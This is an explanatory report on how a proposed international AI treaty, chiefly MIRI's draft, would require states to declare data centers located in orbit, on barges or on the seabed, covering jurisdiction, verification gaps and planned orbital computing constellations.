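# Data Centers in Orbit, at Sea and Under Water: Which State Would Have to Declare Them Under an AI Treaty

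## Declaring a data center, and why its location matters

An AI data center houses, powers and cools large numbers of specialized computer chips, which companies use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Almost all AI data centers are on land, inside the borders of a single state. Companies and governments have started to put the same kind of hardware on satellites, floating platforms and the seabed. All of outer space and much of the ocean belong to no state.

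Several detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI would have each state report its large data centers to the other members or to a common body. No such agreement is in force. If governments ever negotiate one, they will need a rule for facilities that no state would naturally list as its own.

### What a declaration is

Arms control treaties have used reports of this kind for decades. A declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells the other members of a treaty, or the body that runs it, what it has of the things the treaty covers. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations' disarmament research institute and a London research center on verification, a typical declaration gives the location, number, characteristics and status of the equipment in question, along with details of restricted activities. The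 first one, the baseline declaration, usually comes soon after signature or entry into force, and later ones report what has changed since. A declared facility is a site that a state has identified as subject to the treaty. (Usage differs between treaties, and UNIDIR and VERTIC offer their distinctions only as a guide.)

A duty to declare can be very specific. *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to declare, within 30 days of joining, whether it has any chemical weapons. If it does, it must give their precise location, the total quantity and a detailed inventory. A state with none must still declare that it has none, so others have a claim they can check.

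States make declarations so that others can check them. Under New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors could then pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the number stayed visible.

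A count like that shows whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, since inspectors only visit the sites on the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses. According to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency spent the 1990s strengthening its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness, which led to a new model protocol in 1997. For data centers in unusual places, completeness is harder to verify than correctness.

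### Why AI proposals start with data centers

Building a powerful AI system takes data, algorithms and chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are the easiest of the three to put verifiable controls on, because only chips are physical objects. Chips are also expensive and specialized, and the most advanced systems need thousands of them. For these reasons, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think verification is practical, and their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put every large cluster of chips in a declared facility.

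How large is large? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look only at computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Going lower, they argue, could mean intruding on consumer hardware, and it would take more precise methods of checking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for an international AI agency, likewise keeps inspections to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. The MIRI draft sets its line far lower, at 16 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.)

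Rules on AI computing also distinguish between training and inference, which can use the same chips. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

The largest data centers are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI, in *Google Omaha* (2026), estimates that a single Google site in Nebraska holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts of power for its computers. It based this on satellite images, regulatory filings and what it knows about the chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group explains that modern AI data centers produce so much heat that the cooling units extend around the buildings or onto the roofs, where analysts can count the fans in satellite images. By August 2026, Epoch AI's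 *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

Outside evidence of this kind can reveal a false or careless statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between company announcements and satellite images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee.

This would not work for every cluster a treaty might cover. At the Omaha site's ratio of power to computing, 16 H100-equivalents would draw about 19 kilowatts, and a cluster that small could not be found by counting fans from space. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put more weight on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be difficult to detect, many small sites may increasingly be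 able to train a model together, and only a narrow supply chain makes the chips. They would also monitor data centers. In the simplest version of their scheme, inspectors visit, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave.

Once a data center is declared, a treaty body knows its address and chip count, and inspectors have a site to visit. All of this assumes that there is a state on whose behalf someone will let the inspectors in.

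### How a state comes to have authority over a facility

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules. States claim it on several grounds, and four of them matter here.

Territory is the most familiar ground for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, and also conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside them. States less often invoke nationality, which lets them regulate their own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) discusses both grounds as they apply to data centers. A third ground is the flag, which places a ship on the high seas, beyond any state's waters, under the law of the state whose flag it flies. Similarly, under space law, the state that enters a satellite in its national register keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit.

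These grounds overlap. A data center in one country may have an operator from a second and hold the data of users in a third, and Richardson and colleagues point out that all three governments may assert a claim. They collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

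Jurisdiction is easy to confuse with three other things, and treaties attach different consequences to each.

Panama's law applies aboard a Panamanian tanker in the middle of the Pacific, so Panama has jurisdiction there. While no Panamanian official is nearby, it has very little control, which means actual power over a place or an activity. An army that occupies a foreign town controls the chemical plant in it, although the town is not part of the army's country.

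Responsibility means that a state has to answer for a breach of international law. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the basic agreement of space law, a state also has to answer for its private companies if their satellite activities break the treaty's rules, even if nobody was hurt. Liability is the duty to pay for damage. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

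Jurisdiction and control matter most for declarations. The duty to declare chemical weapons extends to any place under a state's "jurisdiction or control", so either one is enough. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements list territory, jurisdiction and control separately, as the IAEA glossary shows. Liability is a poor guide to which state should declare, because a state can owe compensation for damage caused by a satellite launched from its territory while knowing almost nothing about the computers on board.

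### What a facility loses when it leaves the land

Territory became the default for data centers because they are large, stay in one place, and depend on their surroundings. The host state grants the building permit and oversees the grid connection, and if the operator ignores an order, it can send police or have the power cut off. For a facility on land, the same government usually has both jurisdiction and control. It can have one without the other even there, since, as Richardson and colleagues stress, a government that claims jurisdiction over a data center doesn't necessarily gain control of it. But everyone still expects the host state to declare the facility first.

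The host state also produces paperwork that can help with verification, though most of it is not meant for that. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers used land-use maps and permits for natural gas turbines to find and measure sites. A satellite running on its own solar panels needs no land or gas turbine permit. It will leave other records, such as those of its launch, but different agencies keep them for different purposes.

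A data center on a barge moored in a harbor, or in a capsule on the seabed a few miles from the beach, is legally within the coastal state's territory. Farther out, the coastal state has fewer rights, and on the high seas and in orbit, no state can base jurisdiction on territory. The remaining grounds are the flag, the registry and the nationality of the operator.

A ship's flag and an operator's nationality are weaker grounds than territory for deciding which state must declare a data center. A shipowner can often choose a flag, and some states run open registries that accept owners with almost no other tie to the country. Nationality works only if the operator is known, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator from public sources for 53% of their projects. Those were mostly ordinary facilities with a street address.

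Treaties can still cover the open ocean and outer space. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that an arms control treaty normally applies in its members' territory, but that agreements on outer space or the moon can apply partly or entirely in areas outside any state's control. The drafters have to provide for this, however, and a treaty written with buildings in mind may not mention such areas.

### Four ways a declaration can fail

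A declaration gap exists when a facility that the treaty is meant to cover goes undeclared, or when a state declares it in a way that nobody can check. A state can create a gap by hiding a site it knows it must declare, but it can do that on land too. The four failures below can happen without anyone lying, and each is more likely when a data center is in orbit, at sea or under water.

Suppose a treaty requires each member to declare the data centers on its territory, and a company anchors a computing platform on the high seas. The platform is on no state's territory, so no state has to report it, and leaving it unreported doesn't break the treaty. The IAEA defines an undeclared facility as one that a state was obliged to report and did not. By that standard the platform wouldn't count as undeclared, and a treaty body would have no state to complain to.

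**Several states could have the duty to declare, and each could leave it to another.** Suppose a company from one country owns a computing satellite that is registered in a second country and was launched from a third. If the treaty only requires members to declare what is under their jurisdiction, the company's home state can argue that the duty falls on the state of registry, and the state of registry can argue that it falls on whichever state has jurisdiction over the operators. Both may be sincere. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem with weapons plants that one state had owned on another's territory. In the OPCW's text of the verification annex, the state where the plant stands must arrange with the other state for the declaration to be made, and must explain why if it can't. That is a sensible tiebreaker, but it depends on territory, and a satellite in orbit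 isn't on any state's territory.

**The state that would have to declare the data center is outside the treaty.** The rule may be clear, for example that a ship full of servers is declared by its flag state, but that state never joined. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, a verification system cannot legally verify compliance by states that have chosen to stay out. The same problem exists on land, because a company can build in a country that hasn't signed. But the company then needs a site, a power supply and a government willing to take the pressure that follows. Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork and can be done without moving the ship or its chips.

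**Other governments could verify little of what a state declares about a data center in orbit.** A state might truthfully report a satellite's orbit, owner and exact number of chips. Other governments could probably confirm that something is in that orbit, but they could not send a person to count the chips, a low-tech method that Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start using immediately on land. Baker and colleagues describe a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used, and a treaty that restricts training but permits inference depends on knowing the use. On land, inspectors could at least enter the building and attach monitoring devices to the machines.

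The four failures also need different remedies. Better drafting could deal with a platform that no state has a duty to declare, or a satellite that three states each say another should declare. It can do much less about a flag state that refuses to join the treaty, and it won't get an inspector into orbit. Which of these failures are real problems for data centers in orbit and at sea depends on the treaty's wording, on what space law and the law of the sea already require, and on what anyone has built.

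## What a draft AI treaty would require states to declare

The fullest published AI treaty text is the draft that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. No government has taken it up, and Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses. But the text is specific enough that one can work out, clause by clause, what a state would have to report about a satellite or a barge full of chips.

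The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its members (the "parties") would ban the largest training runs, supervise medium-sized ones and bring most AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. The United States and China would make the main decisions together as an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations and coordinate the inspections.

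### The unit of declaration

States would declare "covered chip clusters", which Article II defines as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, and so would a single large AI rack.

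The memory limit was added later. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a cheater could have spread a training run over thousands of sites, each too small to be covered by the original definition. The draft already banned this, but if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The new version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. The change matters for satellites because a large constellation is also a network of many small sites.

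US Executive Order 14110 set a much higher threshold than MIRI's definition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the order covered cloud providers that hosted clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. By MIRI's measure, that computing threshold is about 100,000 H100s, or half of Google's Omaha site. A cluster had to meet both the computing and networking thresholds, whereas meeting one test is enough for the networking part of MIRI's definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

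Scher and colleagues derived the threshold of 16 H100 chips from their proposed limits on training. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They assume that the chips calculate at low (8-bit) precision and achieve half of their theoretical speed, which gives about 10^15 operations per second for one H100 and 1.6 × 10^16 for sixteen. At that rate, sixteen undeclared chips would reach the lower limit in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years.

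Scher and colleagues also had practical reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether this holds for 1,000 chips, and detection may become quite difficult below 100. They still leave open lowering the limit to eight later.

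If the threshold were thousands of chips, negotiators could probably ignore satellites and barges for some time, but it is 16 chips, and one rack in a shipping container on deck is enough to reach it.

### Article V, applied to a satellite and a barge

Article V requires each party to ensure that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities it has declared to the technical body. Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each party must locate its clusters, consolidate them into those facilities and submit a register. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

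Article II defines 20 terms, and "jurisdiction", "facility", "location" and "transfer" are not among them. For a building in Nebraska this hardly matters.

A flag or registration is enough for jurisdiction, so the draft treaty probably covers a barge that flies a party's flag, even on the high seas, and a satellite that a party has registered. But Article V has no rule for a cluster that several states could claim, or that each could leave for another to declare.

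Scher and colleagues did consider such cases in Article VIII, which restricts AI research. It forbids parties to assist banned research in any of a long list of ways, including hosting it and providing chips for it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each of the three states is responsible for stopping its own part of the work. It is a little surprising that Article V has no equivalent for declarations.

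Article IV, on training, is broader in another way. A party must report large training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so the duty depends on which state has jurisdiction over the company, not only over the machines. If an American company carried out a large training run on a barge in the middle of the Pacific, the United States would have to report it, even if it could argue that some other state should declare the barge.

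The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, or about 1,440 times between quarterly updates, so its position at the moment of declaration is useless. A description of its orbit would be much better. The draft doesn't require one, though a sensible technical body would presumably accept it.

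A barge is slower but in some ways harder to register accurately, because it doesn't follow a predictable path. At five knots, a tug could pull it 10,800 nautical miles in 90 days, which is halfway around the world. Its entry in the register could be correct on the day the state filed it and wrong by thousands of miles at the end of the quarter, even though the state had met its deadline.

It is also unclear whether a satellite or barge can be a "facility" at all. If it can, the state could satisfy the consolidation rule by declaring the object where it is. If it can't, the state would have to take the chips off the barge within 120 days, and for a satellite already in orbit, that would be impossible. (An appendix to the draft is more relaxed. It allows two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, which doesn't fit well with the 120 days in the article.)

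Parties must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before they transfer AI chips. The body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. For satellites, this could be the most valuable clause in the treaty, since the last good opportunity to count the chips is before launch. But it is unclear whether a launch counts as a transfer.

Article V seems to use "transfer" to mean physical movement, which would include a launch, because it refers to routing, custody and transport hubs. But it also describes an international transfer as having a sending party and a receiving party, and there is no one in orbit to receive the chips. Article VI, on chip production and trade, pairs "transfer" with "sale", which suggests that the chips must change hands. In that sense, a company that launches its own satellite from its own country has not transferred the chips.

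Either reading of "transfer" creates a problem for the barge. If every movement of chips is a transfer, the owner must give 14 days' notice and get approval each time a tug moves the barge, except in emergencies such as storms. If only a movement from one facility to another counts, the barge is itself the facility, and it could carry a full load of approved chips from a party's harbor to a non-party's without a transfer. Article VI has a presumption against selling or transferring chips to non-parties, but by the time of a sale the barge could be far from any inspector.

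Article VI does help in another way. The technical body would have new AI chips tracked from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster. This works for a satellite as well as a building, because the chips have to come from a factory on land. A satellite builder could not easily obtain a large number of new chips without saying where they were going. The tracking comes too late for hardware already in orbit when the treaty takes effect, and it doesn't settle which state declares a satellite that carries tracked chips.

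Under Article V, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. On land, this stops people from reporting chips as scrap and then repairing them. In orbit, nobody can collect broken chips, so they would stay on the register. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the economics, assumes that an orbital data center loses about 9% of its computing capacity each year to failures that no one can repair. At that rate, more than a third of the registered capacity would no longer work after five years.

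When a satellite reenters the atmosphere and burns up, its chips are destroyed. The draft treaty doesn't allow parties to destroy chips without oversight, and the technical body has to approve the method. The body could approve reentry and accept tracking data as evidence, but someone would have to write that procedure.

### One cluster or a thousand

Suppose a company launches a thousand satellites, each with the capacity of eight H100s, and connects them in a ring by laser links. Each satellite is below the threshold, but together they have 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 500 times the threshold.

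If a thousand sets of chips form one cluster under the three tests in Article II, their state has to declare all of them. If they are separate sets below the threshold, the state has nothing to declare, because Article V allows them to stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster.

The satellites are probably not in the same place, although the draft doesn't say how close together "co-located" chips must be.

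The bandwidth test is stranger, because the draft defines the figure as the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines. If one adds up all thousand links in the ring, each needs only slightly more than 25 *megabits* per second for the total to pass 25 gigabits. Many home internet connections are faster than that. But Scher and colleagues chose the figure because it exceeds the speed of internet connections outside data centers, which suggests that they meant the connections of a single site, not the total for a thousand. If one counts each satellite's links separately, whether it passes the threshold depends on how fast its lasers are.

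The remaining question is whether the chips work together. Forethought expects limited bandwidth between satellites to confine orbital data centers to inference, at least early on. Each satellite could run its own copy of a small model and answer its own users, so the operator could reasonably say that the satellites aren't working together. But the operator could later link them by uploading new software. A thousand exempt satellites would then become one covered cluster overnight, without any chip being moved or changing hands, and other governments would have little chance of noticing.

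The treaty's purpose clearly favors counting the ring as one cluster. MIRI added the memory limit because small sites can together carry out a large training run. Still, a government that preferred to declare nothing could reasonably argue that the ring is not one cluster.

If each satellite carries more than 16 H100-equivalents, every satellite is a covered cluster by itself, which settles the argument. But the state then has a thousand declared facilities, and Article V also forbids parties to spread their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible. The technical body can order a party to consolidate further. On land, the party can move chips to fewer sites by truck, but nobody can merge a thousand satellites into ten.

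### Twelve hours from an airport

The draft requires declared facilities to be "accessible to physical inspection". Article V suggests, as an example, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but negotiators could choose another time limit.

In effect, the example limits how far a barge can be from shore. A boat traveling at 25 knots covers 300 nautical miles in 12 hours, but inspectors would need some of that time to get from the airport to the dock. A barge in a harbor or some way off the coast would pass easily, but one in the middle of an ocean would fail unless its owner agreed to bring it closer or had a landing pad and a helicopter with enough range.

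Inspectors could arrive above a seabed capsule in an hour, but they couldn't see its chips until the operator raised it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that the company Subsea Cloud claims it could recover its pods in 4 to 16 hours, though nobody has demonstrated this at scale. Even a recovery within that range might miss the 12-hour mark.

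No computing satellite could meet the example, or any version of it that requires a person to visit the chips. Article IV also requires written approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, from American and Chinese inspectors who are "physically present at the training facility". This rules out training of that size in orbit unless the technical body grants one of the exemptions that the article allows for activities such as medical technology.

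Inference is less clear-cut. Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of how operators use their chips, but this doesn't require a person on site, because the permitted methods include tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. A manufacturer could install all of these before launch while inspectors watch. The article also allows methods to vary by facility, and mentions more automated ones for sites sensitive for national security. A flexible technical body could perhaps write a special procedure for satellites.

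Remote monitoring would depend on trustworthy equipment. Scher and colleagues think that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring, and they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off until something better exists. Ansari also says reliable on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, plus another four years before enough chips have it. Until then, Article VII suggests that if the technical body can't be sure what a cluster is doing, the owner must turn it off, and someone must keep verifying that it stays off.

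In effect, the draft forbids parties to operate computing satellites above the threshold until remote monitoring becomes trustworthy. This ban follows from rules that assume inspectors can enter a building. No article states it, and nothing in the commentary suggests that anyone intended it. Some governments might welcome the ban, and a few might make it a condition for joining. Companies with satellites to protect would certainly dispute it, and they could point out that a treaty intended to close down an industry would normally include an explicit ban.

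### Borders, jurisdictions and non-parties

The words that tie a duty to a place change from article to article.

| Provision | Duty | Where it applies | Would it reach a party's satellite, or its barge on the high seas? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article I | Prevent work toward superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Probably |
| Article IV | Limit and report training runs | The party and "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Yes, if the operator is such an entity |
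| Article V | Declare clusters | "within their jurisdiction" | Probably |
| Article X | Admit inspectors to a suspected site | "the nation in which the site is present" | Doubtful, because no nation fits |
| Article XV | Remove clusters before leaving the treaty | "its territory" | No |

Article I looks the broadest. It is reasonable to read "jurisdictions" as including ships and satellites, because the word "borders" would be enough if "jurisdictions" meant only territory. But the same article also refers to "non-Party states and jurisdictions", where the word seems to mean a place with its own government. A state that wanted to keep a satellite out of the treaty could argue that "jurisdictions" has that meaning in both sentences.

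The wording on challenge inspections, which parties can request at a site they suspect, is a clearer weakness. The nation where the site is must grant access within 24 hours, but a barge on the high seas isn't in any nation. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their commentary quotes its wording, which covers any other place under a state's "jurisdiction or control". The treaty article they drafted leaves that phrase out.

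The withdrawal rule has a similar gap. A state that leaves the treaty must remove its covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable, but its satellites aren't on its territory. The state would also have to help certify that it can no longer develop dangerous AI. That might cover the satellites in practice, but the state could keep the hardware and argue that the removal rule doesn't apply to it.

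The draft relies on denying chips to states that never join. Under Article I, only parties may carry out supervised AI activities, and only they may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members don't have to enforce the ban on superintelligence against outsiders, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others who do.

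No party would have to declare a barge that flies a non-party's flag, has an owner from the same country, and sits in waters where no party has jurisdiction. Parties would refuse to sell it chips, and could impose sanctions if it got some anyway. If there were credible evidence that someone aboard was working toward superintelligence, Article XII would authorize parties to seize the chips or disable the hardware by force, as a last resort, even though none of them had a duty to report the barge. Whether the law of the sea would let them board is a separate question.

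The draft has no provision on spacecraft, commercial ships, sea platforms or the high seas. The commentary cites the Outer Space Treaty only as a precedent for how states can amend a treaty and how much notice they must give before leaving one.

### How other proposals describe the same duty

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty for a global cap on AI computing is much shorter, and its reporting clause has no geographical limit. Each state would report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. The clause doesn't specify whose hardware, or how much makes a large concentration. It could equally cover everything a state's companies own anywhere, including hardware on satellites and barges, or only hardware inside the country. Most governments would probably choose the narrower reading if the broader one was inconvenient.

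Elsewhere that draft is more territorial. States would negotiate a procedure for outside evaluators to investigate "within their borders", and each would regulate developers active under its jurisdiction. It doesn't mention space or the sea either. In both treaties, the duty to report hardware can reach further than the duty to allow its inspection, so a state might have to report a data center in orbit or on the high seas without having to let anyone inspect it.

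A third approach is to attach the rules to the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that combines export controls, a chip registry, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the hardware. One mechanism licenses a chip for a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until a regulator or treaty body issues a new license, which can be sent digitally.

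This licensing would work about as well in orbit as on land. The operator of a satellite would have to keep applying for licenses, so the licensing body would know that the chips existed and who was using them, even if no state had declared them. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the version that could be ready within a year as weak against tampering, because it depends on the chip's built-in software. One of their grounds for refusing a license is also that someone has moved the chip to a "prohibited jurisdiction", so for a chip in orbit, the licensing body would first have to decide which state's jurisdiction it was in.

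Researchers who compare these proposals have mostly asked whether the technology would work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight proposals and find that only MIRI's draft would consolidate chips into monitored facilities, the rule that fits satellites worst. They explicitly set aside legal and sovereignty problems. Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could secretly build an underwater data center and how others might detect it. Those are the right questions if the state is trying to cheat, but they don't help with a barge that everyone can see and that each government believes another should declare. Forethought raises the legal side for satellites only in passing, noting that AI developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction over computing in space.

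## Data centers in orbit: what has flown, been licensed and been proposed

Very little AI hardware is in orbit so far. The American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by spring 2026, and according to Forethought, its operators have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 on them. The Canadian company Kepler has put computing nodes on its communications satellites.

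The data centers in orbit so far are all small. Starcloud-1 has one-sixteenth of the computing capacity above which MIRI's draft treaty would require a declaration. Forethought groups it with satellites that have a few kilowatts of computing each, while a single large AI rack on the ground draws more than 100 kilowatts. If the treaty took effect today, states would probably have nothing in orbit to declare.

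In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported that Starcloud planned to launch a larger satellite, Starcloud-2, in October with about 8 kilowatts of power. An H100 needs roughly one kilowatt, including its share of the supporting equipment, so Starcloud-2 alone could run about eight H100s, or about half the threshold.

The plans are far bigger than the hardware.

### The Starmind license

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to companies in the United States, approved SpaceX's application for Starmind, a system of up to one million computing satellites. Forethought estimates that a million is about 50 times the number of satellites now in orbit.

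In its January application, SpaceX asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Some satellites would fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and others in sun-synchronous orbits, where a satellite crosses the equator at the same local time on every pass. If that time is dawn or dusk, the satellite stays above the line between day and night, and its solar panels are almost always in sunlight.

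According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the FCC approved a narrower range, from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, and deferred part of the application. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) describes six altitude bands in this range. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two below 600 kilometers. SpaceX must file a final plan for disposing of dead satellites before it can use the other four, which start at 686 kilometers or higher.

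The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to reenter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC hasn't decided yet. The decision matters for declarations because, under MIRI's draft, chips in orbit around the Sun would stay on a state's register forever.

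To keep the license, SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by November 25, 2033. It then needs 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full number by 2040. (SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines altogether.)

These deadlines are a poor guide to when the satellites will fly. SpaceX's *Starmind* page describes a factory under construction in Bastrop, Texas, from which the company hopes to deploy thousands of satellites starting as soon as late 2027. But SpaceX could also launch nothing for almost seven years and keep its license. The license covers little beyond radio frequencies and debris, though the FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many of the satellites are in orbit and how many have reentered. These reports will provide an official count of the satellites, but apparently not of their chips.

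### Other companies and their filings

SpaceX is the only company with FCC approval for orbital data centers. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, cites the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization, which lists nine companies with plans for such centers. Five of the nine are American and need the FCC's approval for their frequencies. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is among the companies with plans. EconoTimes reports that the FCC is still reviewing other proposals.

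Starcloud has filed for 80,000 satellites. According to *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, the company had raised $34 million by then, or $425 per satellite. Such a filing reserves a place in the queue, but it is weak evidence that anyone will build the satellites.

Google's more modest plan, Project Suncatcher, is a design for a cluster of 81 satellites carrying the company's own AI chips. Michigan Public reports that Google plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027. Smaller companies such as Aetherflux and Ramon.Space have also entered the field.

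Some people in the industry expect fast growth. The head of computing at xAI, the AI lab that SpaceX now owns, has reportedly bet his counterpart at Anthropic that 1% of the world's computing will be in orbit by 2028.

### Linked satellites or one station

SpaceX, Google and Blue Origin favor a constellation of many separate satellites linked by lasers, each with its own chips and solar panels. In the long term, Starcloud plans a station made of modules of about 40 megawatts each. Rockets would carry up the modules, which would dock to a central spine and share one very large solar array.

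A constellation is much closer than the station to what companies can already do. SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink internet satellites in 2025, and Forethought thinks the company could adapt much of the infrastructure that produces them. Nobody has yet attempted the kind of in-orbit assembly the station needs. The station's advantage is that its modules would be physically connected, so the chips could exchange data about as fast as they do on the ground.

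Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry about 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. That is plenty for inference, because a single satellite can answer each user's request alone. The trip to low orbit and back adds only a few milliseconds.

Frontier training is different, because thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step. If the model has a trillion adjustable numbers and the correction to each takes two bytes, one full set of corrections is 16 terabits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. In a run of 100,000 steps, a satellite would spend about half a year just sending one set per step to a neighbor.

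Google wants to solve this by flying its satellites a kilometer or less apart. It thinks each pair of laser terminals could carry 1 to 2 terabits per second at that distance, which would cut the 160 seconds to between 8 and 16. But the satellites would have to hold a very tight formation and have enough of these links to match a data center's internal network. This is why Forethought expects orbital data centers to run mostly inference at first. SpaceX seems to agree, since its filing lists large-scale inference as a purpose, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*.

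 Slow links don't rule out training altogether, because engineers can make the exchanges smaller or less frequent at some cost in efficiency.

Link speeds also matter for the networking test in MIRI's draft, which sets a threshold of 25 gigabits per second. Today's laser links fall on both sides of that threshold, so two constellations of small satellites with the same chips could have different obligations. Google's planned links would be 40 to 80 times the threshold. A station would be one object with one entry on the register, however fast its links are.

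### When orbit might become cheaper

The economic case for orbital data centers depends on energy. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and needs almost no batteries. This advantage has to be weighed against the cost of launch. Forethought's May 2026 cost model compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit over five years.

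| Scenario | Launch cost per kg | Total over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground, off the grid, solar and batteries | none | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, on the grid | none | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off the grid, solar with gas backup | none | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centers would cost the same as ones on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram. The price was about $1,500 when Forethought wrote, and WYSU (2026) puts the current price at around $1,000. WYSU also reports that Google thinks orbital data centers begin to make sense at $200. Every scenario includes the same $25.6 billion for computing hardware, which limits the savings from moving to orbit. Even the optimistic orbital scenario is only 18% cheaper than the cheapest one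 on the ground.

The model has several assumptions that could turn out wrong:

- Nobody repairs anything in orbit. Forethought takes its 9% annual failure rate from a cluster of 16,384 H100s that Meta ran on the ground, and adds 38% to the cost of launch and non-chip hardware to make up for the losses. Failure rates in orbit could be higher or lower.
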